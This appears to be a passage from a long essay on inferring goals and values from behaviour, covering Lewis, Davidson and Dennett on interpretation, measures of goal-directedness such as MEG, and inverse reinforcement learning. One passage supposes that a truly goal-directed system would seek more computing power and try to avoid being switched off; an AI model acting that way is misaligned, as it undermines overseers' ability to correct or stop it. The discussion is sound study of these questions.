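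In Steiner's example, ten models of someone's taste in food rate a strange meal out of 10. Nine give it 2, and the last gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a machine that chose by average rating would serve it over a familiar dish that all ten rate at 7, while a machine that chose by median would serve the familiar dish. Steiner thinks averaging would make sense if one of the models were the true one and we didn't know which, but that since none is, we are free to prefer meals that the models rate similarly. However, someone who believes in true values could also reject the average, because a utility scale has no fixed units and the tenth model's 1,000 may not be comparable with the others' 2.

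One reader objected to staying where the models agree because the future is different from the past, especially if machines are inventing new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. Steiner accepts that ruling out unfamiliar situations could be a serious drawback if we wanted to make large changes to the world.

The smoker's frames, though, disagree about an ordinary Monday evening. We could try to help her in a way that is acceptable in all of them, such as by offering her a time-locked box for her cigarettes. In the weekly frame she will ignore it, which does no harm, and in the craving frame it may be what she needs. But if she accepts it on Wednesday, when her craving is mild, and locks her cigarettes away until Saturday, then in the evening frame Wednesday's agent has overruled Thursday's and Friday's.

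## How have philosophers of mind ruled out absurd attributions?

Philosophers of mind faced a more general form of the smoker's problem decades before AI researchers did. They asked how the physical facts about a person could determine what the person believes and wants. They also asked why some attributions seem absurd even when they fit everything the person does, such as saying that someone wants a saucer of mud for its own sake.

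### Getting from particles to desires

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the mass and charge of every particle in him, his whole physical history, and how he would have moved if things had been different. From this alone, we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, to the extent that anything does, rather than recommending a way to get to know people.

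Lewis's answer is that we all share a common-sense theory of how beliefs, desires, perceptions and behaviour normally go together, and that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever roughly fits this theory. Lewis breaks it down into six principles:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
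- Truthfulness: he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: he is normally disposed to say what he believes.
- The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to start with the first two principles, using them to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his movements and the evidence he has encountered. At this stage, his speech counts as just more behaviour. We then use truthfulness and generativity to find the meanings of his sentences, and the triangle principle to restate his beliefs and desires in his own words. After that, manifestation should hold automatically. Where the principles conflict, we have to find the best balance.

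Rationalisation by itself excludes very little. It requires that whatever Karl does has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest, among a "suitable" set of alternatives. His trivial utility function meets this requirement, and so does a function that gives everything the same value. We also have to choose the suitable alternatives ourselves. We therefore have to rely mostly on charity to rule out absurd attributions.

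### What charity demands

Lewis took the principle of charity from Donald Davidson, whose main interest was language. In Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language or the details of the speaker's beliefs must work out meanings and beliefs together. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. He may mean that there is a lion and be right, or mean that there isn't one and be wrong every time. Reversing both the meaning and the belief leaves his behaviour unchanged, as does reversing both the planner and the reward function. The principle of charity favours the first reading. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Davidson wants an interpretation on which the speaker is, in the interpreter's judgement, consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

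Lewis thinks a crude version of this would be too generous. We shouldn't credit Karl with beliefs he has had no reason to form, and we should expect him to make the mistakes we would have made in his place. Lewis therefore suggests that we interpret Karl as sharing our basic values and our method of learning from evidence. The method should account for both our beliefs and Karl's, given the evidence each of us has had, and the values should do the same for desires. The match need only be approximate, because upbringing can change what people value, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

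Charity excludes the smoker's trivial utility function, because hardly anyone thinks it good in itself to smoke on Mondays and abstain on Wednesdays. It helps less in deciding whether she wants to stop. An interpreter who puts health first will probably say that she does, while one who enjoys cigarettes may find it more reasonable to want to smoke. Lewis expects the complaint that charity relies on our own opinions, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to interpret people without relying on opinions, but that reliance makes charity a clear case of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

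Some philosophers deny that interpretation has to be charitable. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn argues that Davidson's view has the absurd consequence that traditional doubts about whether the external world exists could never arise. McGinn would start from what a person perceives and then attribute beliefs and meanings.

### Why fitting the behaviour isn't enough

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis proves that perverse interpretations can fit a person's behaviour perfectly. Suppose Karl posts a saucer to his sister and never finds out what happened to it. Either it reached her, or it fell off the van into a ditch and filled with mud. Here are two interpretations of Karl:

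| | Probability that it reaches her | Value to Karl | Probability that it fills with mud | Value to Karl | Expected value of posting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Perverse | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

If keeping the saucer is worth 5 to him, he should post it under either interpretation. Under the second, he posts it because he wants there to be a saucer of mud and thinks this is a good way to get one.

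In his general argument, Lewis sorts possible worlds into groups so that Karl receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in every world in a group. How well an interpretation fits him depends only on each group's total probability and average value. Swapping the probabilities and values of two worlds in the same group leaves that total and average unchanged, so we can turn any reasonable interpretation into a perverse one that fits equally well. Watching Karl for longer doesn't help, because the swapped worlds differ only in things he never observes.

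Armstrong and Mindermann got their result by changing the planner. Lewis keeps Karl perfectly rational and changes Karl's beliefs instead, so an observer who knew that Karl never made a mistake would still face the problem.

### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy relies on the idea that some properties, which he calls more natural, reflect real similarities between things better than others do. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, compare being negatively charged with being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Things with the first property really are alike, while an electron and a spoon handle share the second only because of how we defined it. Lewis proposes that, other things being equal, people's beliefs and desires concern the more natural properties. For instance, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on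 a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

The smoker's trivial utility function has the same patchwork character, so this principle counts heavily against it, though the principle still allows for odd desires. Lewis discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which is the same as addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 when the numbers are large enough. If someone has only done small sums, their behaviour fits both operations. Lewis thinks they are adding by default, because quaddition is less natural. They could intend to quadd, but only if they said or thought something that fits badly with addition. Similarly, if the smoker told her friends that she had vowed to give up cigarettes on Wednesdays, we would have a reason to attribute a wish about Wednesdays to her.

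Naturalness doesn't exclude the saucer of mud, since being a saucer of mud is about as natural as being a saucer of milk. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis placed separate limits on the basic desires people can have, the hypotheses they find plausible before seeing evidence, and the contents of their beliefs and desires. The first limit rules out a basic desire for a saucer of mud, whereas naturalness is part of the third. Elliott considers naturalness inessential to Lewis's theory. We also can't use naturalness to determine whether the smoker wants to smoke or to stop, because neither desire is a patchwork.

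Naturalness would help rule out the invented language in which someone's favourite account of a person is a single character long. Lewis discusses the same trick in connection with the laws of nature. We can take any theory, however complicated, and define "F" to apply to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" then states the theory in three words. To prevent this, Lewis compares theories only in languages whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. This seems reasonable, but it works only if some properties really are perfectly natural and others are not, and Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers regard the idea as a serious step backwards.

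Lewis regards the preference for natural properties as part of what makes a state a desire for one thing and not another. He doesn't regard it as a rule of thumb for interpreters or a discovery about what people happen to like. If Lewis is right, it can be a fact about the smoker that she doesn't want the patchwork, whether or not anyone interprets her.

Even so, the principles may not single out one set of desires. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example, and the smoker seems to be another. But Lewis denies that two conflicting interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both be perfect. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the principles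 yet. Lewis calls this a "credo", and it is more a statement of faith than an argument, because he wouldn't count any such proof against it.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett begins with prediction. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances that we can take towards a chess computer when we want to know its next move:

- The physical stance: we work out what its parts will do from their physical state and the laws of nature.
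- The design stance: we assume that it works as its designers intended, and follow its program.
- The intentional stance: we assume that it has certain information and wants to win, and ask what the most rational move would be.

The physical stance would work in principle but is far too slow, and a good chess program is too complex for even its designers to follow step by step. An opponent therefore does best to treat the computer as a rational player. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to then ask whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. Taking the intentional stance is a practical decision, and it would be sensible for someone repairing the machine to take a different one.

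To apply this stance to living things, we need some idea of what they want. Dennett starts with what they need to survive and reproduce, assuming that natural selection has designed them well. This excludes the trivial utility function, since no creature needs to smoke on four particular evenings. But like other appeals to biology, this approach can't easily explain why someone would knowingly risk their health for pleasure.

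The stance also includes a rule about what to revise when a prediction fails. Dennett observes that we first suppose the person didn't know something, or cared about something else, and only later question their rationality. If we never questioned it, we could attribute every mistake to ignorance or different desires. The desires we attribute to someone therefore depend partly on how soon we are willing to call them irrational.

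### What the perfect physicists miss

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's views, describes the perfect physicists mentioned earlier as Martians so intelligent that we seem as simple to them as thermostats seem to us. They never need to attribute a belief or desire to anyone, but Dennett thinks they would still be missing something objective.

Suppose the smoker runs out of cigarettes. She might walk to a shop, borrow one from a neighbour or search her old coats. The Martians could calculate her movements in each case, but they would see three unrelated physical processes. We can predict that she will do something like this because we know she wants a cigarette.

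In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, we can describe any picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, we can instead say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so the description is still shorter than the full list when it includes a few exceptions.

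We can't shorten the message by calling the picture "F" and sending one letter, because a general system would need a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures. An average name would be about as long as the list it replaces.

Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. With a large enough grid, we could build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. An observer who applied the rule to trillions of cells would predict every one correctly but might never notice the chess. An observer who did notice could predict the next few moves by working out which moves are good. Those predictions would sometimes be wrong, for example if the program played badly, but they would take far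 less calculation.

A trivial utility function that lists points for each evening fails this test because it is no shorter than a record of what the smoker did. One built from a short rule, such as "smokes except on Wednesdays", would be almost as short as the rule, but as with Tyler's wrapper, the points would add nothing to the rule's predictions. By contrast, saying she wants cigarettes also predicts the trip to the shop and the search through the coats.

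### When two good patterns disagree

Dennett accepts that two patterns in the same data can both be real. Suppose two of the smoker's friends have different accounts of what she wants, and each uses their own account to predict what she will do on 100 evenings. They agree and are right on 70 evenings, agree and are wrong on 10, and disagree on the other 20, when each is right half the time. Each friend is therefore right on 80 evenings and treats their own failures as noise. If there is no regularity in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

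In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have different interpretations of a woman called Ella, and only Brown's predicts that she will kill herself. Dennett thinks that her suicide would not prove Brown right, because Brown may have been wrong as often as Jones about other things, such as what Ella would order for dinner. Some interpretations are still plainly mistaken, such as one we could defend only by supposing that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. But Dennett thinks that two interpretations could do equally well in the long run, with no deeper fact to settle which of them describes her real beliefs and desires.

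Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation could be correct, but compared them to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett replies that the comparison fails because Brown and Jones sometimes expect different behaviour, while equivalent Celsius and Fahrenheit readings never conflict.

Dennett describes a case closer to the smoker's in a footnote. Two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If this also applies to people, there may be no answer to whether the smoker's mistake was smoking on four evenings or abstaining on Wednesday. The observer would then have to choose an interpretation, although how well each one predicts her behaviour would still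 be a fact about her.

### Making room for mistakes

All these theories assume that people are at least fairly rational, which makes it hard to describe their mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) accuses Dennett of an "infatuation with idealized rationality". If we always attribute to people the beliefs and desires they ought to have, and assume they act rationally on them, we cannot describe someone who reasons badly.

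Stich retells Dennett's example of two robots modelled on a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's. Sally performs the same actions but computes them differently, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires. Attributing the same beliefs and desires to them is convenient for predicting their actions, but it leaves out the processes that would explain their different mistakes. Stich wants a "derationalized" version of the theory, which drops both the assumption of rationality and Dennett's view of beliefs and desires as useful fictions. Attributing a desire would then be a claim about what goes on inside a person. However, the assumption of rationality was also a reason to reject strange desires, so without it something else would have to exclude the trivial utility function.

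According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as necessary. Where someone's rationality breaks down, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want.

Lewis's theory allows for more error than the 1974 paper might suggest. Elliott stresses that it requires only near-enough rationality. In postscripts published in 1983, Lewis adds that we should interpret people in general before interpreting Karl. If one pocket calculator has a fault, we still read its memory in the way that works for other calculators of that model. Similarly, a state of the smoker's brain could be a resolution to stop, even if it usually fails, because states like it usually lead people to do what they have resolved to do. *Reduction of Mind* even allows for a madman whose mental states have completely abnormal causes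 and effects, as long as such people are exceptions. Comparing the smoker with other people therefore gives us a reason to call her smoking a mistake, even though her own behaviour doesn't. But an observer would first have to know how to interpret most people.

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how rational someone must be to have beliefs and desires at all. His example is a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs to save the photograph, as Holmes expected. Holmes couldn't have predicted this if people's beliefs and desires had no influence on their actions. But if having beliefs and desires required doing everything that one's beliefs imply would satisfy one's desires, someone who was occasionally careless or forgetful wouldn't have any. Nobody has enough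 time or memory to meet that standard. Cherniak concludes that having beliefs and desires requires doing some of these things, but not necessarily all.

This condition is too weak by itself. If the smoker tossed a coin every evening to decide whether to smoke, the probability that she would abstain at least once in five evenings, and so serve a wish to stop, would be 31/32. She would be just as likely to smoke at least once, and so serve a wish to smoke. Cherniak therefore adds that a person must not do too many things that go against their supposed desires, but doesn't say how many are too many. The smoker goes against a wish to stop on four evenings out of five. A strict limit would mean that she doesn't want to stop, whatever she says, while a loose one would allow us to attribute either wish to her.

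Cherniak presents these as conditions an agent must meet to have beliefs and desires at all, not as a method for choosing between interpretations. They don't exclude the trivial utility function, under which the agent never does anything inappropriate.

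## Can one measure how well a goal explains behaviour?

Dennett's test for real patterns suggests that we can measure how informative a goal is by comparing the length of a description that uses the goal with the length of a plain list of what the agent does. Suppose someone chooses between every pair of 20 fruits. There are 190 pairs, so listing the choices takes 190 bits. If the choices match a ranking, we can state the ranking instead, which takes about 61 bits because there are roughly 2⁶¹ ways to order 20 fruits. If we split the outcomes so finely that none recurs, some ranking always fits, but stating it takes no fewer bits than listing the choices.

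### Shorter than a list

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez uses program length to separate the twitching robot from agents with goals. He calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. To predict the robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. We could also write one that models the whole world, assigns utility 1 to the actual consequences of twitching and 0 to all others, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility. The second program is far longer and predicts no better.

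Fernandez also considers how someone who really had this goal would behave. They would have to bring about exactly those consequences without knowing which twitches produce them, so they would want more computing power to work it out and would try to make sure nobody switched them off, but the robot does neither.

Fernandez accepts that program length depends on the language, but thinks there is a limit to how much this can make people disagree about how agent-like a system is. As with the planners and rewards earlier, this limit is reassuring only if the difference between languages is small.

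Fernandez offers a second version of the test, based on effort. Under this version, a system is goal-directed if the easiest way to predict it is to treat it as trying to achieve something, as with Dennett's chess computer. Shah replied that this includes too much. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals, because they have no better way to predict them, yet there is no risk of those laptops taking over the world. This is a good objection to a test that depends on what the observer knows. It has less force against a test based on program length, because the length of the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge.

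Another commenter thought the test was hard to apply. To find out whether a utility function gives the shortest prediction of what a machine will do, we first have to work out what it will do, and by then we can check directly for anything dangerous.

A defender of utility theory has claimed more boldly that the behaviour of very capable agents will tend to follow from simple utility functions, even when their policies are complicated. This claim has content because it could turn out to be false, but the defender admitted having no firm argument for it.

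### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg expressed the comparison in probabilities. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method treats simpler utility functions as more probable and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes a random one. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an observed system is an agent.

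In a simplified example, a mouse runs through a maze with 100 junctions, each with four exits. To describe the mouse as a device, we list the exit it takes at each junction, which needs 2 bits for each junction, or 200 bits in all. To describe it as an agent, suppose we need 100 bits for a program that finds routes and 6 bits to specify which of 64 places is its goal, or 106 bits in all. The agent description is 94 bits shorter, so if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the agent explanation starts out 2^94 times as probable as the device explanation.

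The agent explanation loses some of this lead when the mouse makes mistakes. If an agent takes the best exit 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks any of the four at random, each correct turn has a probability of 0.925 and each particular wrong turn has a probability of 0.025. A run with five wrong turns adds about 37 bits to the agent explanation, which is still 57 bits ahead. In a maze with only 20 junctions, however, the list takes 40 bits and the device explanation is ahead even if the mouse never goes wrong, because 20 turns are too few to justify the length of the route-finding program.

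A trivial utility function always gives a slightly longer explanation than the device one, because it contains the whole list of turns and we also need a program to act on it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues score goals by how well they predict behaviour instead of by length. They call a decision goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it by supposing that it optimises that function. They needed a way to derive predictions from a utility function without assuming that only perfect agents have goals. So for each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. This gives policies of every degree of competence, from always choosing best to always choosing worst,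 without further assumptions about the agent.

The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log m(D) − log 1/n ) ].

The sum is over the agent's decisions D, and n is the number of options in each. m is one of the most random policies, and m(D) is the probability it gives to the decision the agent actually makes, given what the agent observes. E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π, and we choose the m that makes the result largest. MEG therefore measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent than a blind guess would.

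In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with this expected utility also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It is Boltzmann-rational, with a rationality parameter β of log 2. Using natural logarithms, its average log probability is

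0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

while a blind guess scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score measures how strongly the evidence favours the best-fitting policy over random choice. If we watch the mouse 100 times and it goes towards the cheese on 80 of them, that record is about 235 million times as probable under the best-fitting policy as under coin tosses (e to the power of 100 × 0.193). Problems with more decisions or options can provide more evidence, so their highest possible score is higher.

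Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the MEG score, because β can be divided by that number. This is an improvement on an older method from inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to fixing β at 1. For a mouse that always goes for the cheese, the older method's predictions score −0.13 with the utilities above and −0.018 if we double them. Doubling the utilities would therefore make the mouse seem more goal-directed, although utilities have no natural unit.

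MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has a MEG of zero with respect to anything it can't affect. If no decision affects U, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them predicts behaviour no better than chance. This stops us from concluding that a rock wants the sun to rise. But it also means that MEG can miss goals that agents pursue because of false beliefs. Suppose a football fan wears a lucky scarf to every match because they want their team to win. The scarf doesn't affect the result, so the fan's choice of clothes gets a score of zero for that goal.

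### Searching for the goal

Often we don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of target variables, score every utility function that depends only on those variables, and take the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to test: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

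They also prove a result about goals that serve other goals. If the agent's decision tells us nothing more about the final result once we know some intermediate facts, the agent must look at least as goal-directed towards those facts as towards the final result. For example, if a smoker's choice is related to how calm she feels later only through the nicotine in her blood, her MEG for nicotine is at least as high as her MEG for calm. This helps with detecting goals, because an agent with plans for next week will already seem to have goals for tomorrow. It is less helpful to a friend who wants to know whether the smoker would be just as happy with another way of calming down.

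If the utility function is known, a computer can find the score by adjusting β until the model policy achieves as much utility as the real one. If the function is unknown, the computer adjusts it as well. MacDermott and colleagues represented the function with a small neural network. With this method, the search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower limit.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and at each step the wind has a 30 per cent chance of blowing it an extra square up. In one experiment, they varied how often the agent acted at random, from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. Both scores fell as its behaviour became more random, as one would hope.

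In their other experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along the edges, and scored an optimal agent each time. The agent's score for its true reward function fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. But its score stayed high when the computer searched for the best function. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the function it was really optimising. The method correctly detected that the agent had a goal, but the goal that scored highest was too narrow.

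### Choosing what to measure

The trivial utility function becomes a problem again if the target variables include the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy that never acts randomly then gets the highest possible score, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the target variables, for instance by using only the states of a grid, much as Ng and Russell let rewards depend only on states.

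The same thing happens with the smoker's week. Suppose she remembers each evening what she did on the earlier ones. Her score depends on what we let her care about:

| What her utility may depend on | Goal with the highest score | MEG | Her week compared with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | None | 0 | Equally probable |
| Whether she smokes, with every evening counting the same | To smoke more, or to smoke less (a tie) | 0.96 | 2.6 times as probable |
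| The total number of evenings on which she smokes | To smoke on exactly four | 1.86 | 6.4 times as probable |
| Which evenings she smokes on | To have exactly this week | 3.47 | 32 times as probable |

In the third row, five of the 32 possible weeks contain four evenings of smoking, and the best model treats them as equally likely, so her actual week has a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/32. The last row shows the trivial utility function, which gets the highest score that five choices between two options allow. Adding detail to the target can only raise the score or leave it the same, because every function of the coarser description is also a function of the finer one. We therefore can't choose the target by its score alone. A penalty for complicated utility functions, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an alternative, would count against added detail, but we would have to decide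 how large to make it.

A score can also be too low because we didn't measure what the agent cares about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goals that a particular set of variables provides. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the agent has no goals. They add that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. Looking inside a neural network might reveal which variables matter to it, though they think the methods for this are still immature.

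### Cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with variations on the mouse:

- The mouse is looking for cheese, but there isn't any. Every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour.
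- A black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so again we can't tell whether it was trying to.

Rajcic and Søgaard think cases like the first make the definition too permissive, since any agent would count as directed at anything it cannot influence. This seems wrong, because MEG gives the mouse without cheese the lowest possible score, zero. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because every behaviour scores zero. They accept that the result about influence may deal with the stone too. They think the verdict on the black hole depends on how we model the situation, for example on whether falling in from the left and falling in from the right count as different outcomes.

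These cases do show that the score doesn't separate wanting something from being able to get it. A hungry mouse still wants cheese in an empty maze, where it can't get any. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a possible remedy. Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, and others propose measuring what an agent can do in controlled conditions and then seeing how fully it uses that ability for a given task.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese or just an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how, in general, we could distinguish a goal described by n statements from one described by the same statements plus one more. MEG failed to do this in CliffWorld. We could sometimes separate such goals by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another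 kind, but there is always a further distinction we haven't tested.

Another example has two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and see the other move, and each takes the other into account when deciding what to do. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other needs to know which. MEG can't represent this directly because its causal diagram assumes a single agent and no loops. Game theory can, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and we have to assume in advance whether the mice are competing or cooperating. This is a serious practical limit because people nearly always act with other people in mind, but there may still be a fact about what each mouse is after.

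Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods that look inside a system have the same problems. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether it had been trained with frequent or only occasional feedback, and took occasional feedback to indicate goal-directedness. Somebody still has to decide which of the classifier's examples count as having goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this. The choice of model and variables depends on the observer, but two observers who made the same choices would calculate the same score.

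### Agents "as if"

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask when it is consistent to treat a system as if it had goals and beliefs. They leave open whether a true agent needs anything more, so they can include thermostats, which some writers count as agents and others don't.

One approach starts with an observer who knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in, and a signal that marks success. Whatever the real environment is, this interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined one.

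McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. They also prove that a behaviour is the single best one in some imagined environment if and only if it involves no randomness. For any non-random behaviour, one such environment is one where the system permanently loses all chance of success if it ever acts differently. This is the trivial utility function again, expressed as a strange belief about the world.

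More than one sensible interpretation may fit the same behaviour. Suppose someone needs to get one message to a friend. They phone, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the friend hears the message and leaves for the station. Otherwise the friend misses it and stays at home. The caller can't tell which happened and can send one more message. The caller should send it to the friend's home, because a message to the station could only reach someone who had already heard it. An observer could explain this choice by saying that the caller thinks the friend is probably at the station, or that the caller is certain the friend is at home. McGregor and colleagues show that the second kind of interpretation, in which the agent updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, is always available when nothing limits the agent's thinking.

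Limits on thinking can change the results. For example, a driver may need to leave a motorway at the second exit but be unable to remember whether they have already passed the first. If they always turn off, they take the first exit, and if they never turn off, they miss both. Their best strategy is to turn off with probability ½ at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So someone with limited memory may do best only by acting randomly.

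McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense" a no-go result. It shows that every non-random behaviour is the behaviour of some ideal agent, so agents have no distinctive behaviour by which we could identify them. They present this as a challenge to tests like Orseau, McGill and Legg's, not as proof that such tests are impossible. That test can meet the challenge by treating long and strange goals as improbable from the start, and MEG can meet it by limiting what the goal may be about. Both are assumptions that are not derived from the observed behaviour. McGregor and colleagues do not yet have a way to rank interpretations. They doubt that it will ever be useful to explain a system's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does, and they suspect that considering limits on thinking may help to find better explanations.

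### Does the score tell us which goal?

A high score for a goal means that an agent's success or failure at it is unlikely to be an accident. It doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the goal or avoiding it. In the table of mice, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and the one that goes towards it 20 per cent of the time both score 0.19. They score the same because β can be negative, so reversing both the utility function and the sign of β leaves every prediction unchanged. The same symmetry makes a reward function and its reverse about equally simple.

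Wanting to smoke and wanting to abstain therefore both score 0.96 for the smoker when every evening counts the same. MacDermott and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested that one could correct it by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than it would by acting at random. If the smoker chose at random, she would smoke on two and a half evenings on average. She smokes on four, so wanting to smoke would score +0.96 and wanting to abstain would score −0.96.

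This breaks the tie by assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption is reasonable for a mouse in a corridor, but the smoker's friends would deny that it holds for her evenings. MEG cannot represent a weak will, because its model policies make mistakes at random. If we replaced those policies with the weak-willed planner from earlier, the goal of quitting would predict her week perfectly and score 3.47. The goal of smoking would also score 3.47 if we reversed that planner.

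## What do working methods assume about human error, and what if they are wrong?

If the planner can be anything, a person's behaviour fits every reward function. Working methods therefore restrict the planner before using any behavioural data. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers assume a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. They then calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate reward function, and usually choose the candidate that makes it most probable. The part of the rule that covers human error is a normative assumption, and the inferred values depend on it.

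Researchers infer a reward function instead of just copying people because it also applies in situations where nobody has watched the person. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application so far, at Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting reward function has 360 million parameters, and recommending routes with it improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

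### How much does she want to smoke?

The most common rule is that people are Boltzmann-rational. If smoking is worth u₁ to the smoker and abstaining is worth u₀, she smokes with probability

P(smoke) = exp(βu₁) / (exp(βu₁) + exp(βu₀)),

so the odds of her smoking are exp(β(u₁ − u₀)). Suppose she keeps smoking on 80 per cent of evenings in the long run. The odds are then 4 to 1, which gives

u₁ − u₀ = ln 4 / β.

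The table shows this difference for several planners. A positive number means that she would rather smoke.

| Assumed planner | Value of smoking minus value of abstaining |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 1.39 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 0.69 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = −1 | −1.39 |
| Habit on 50% of evenings, otherwise β = 1 | 0.41 |
| Habit on 70% of evenings, otherwise β = 1 | −0.69 |

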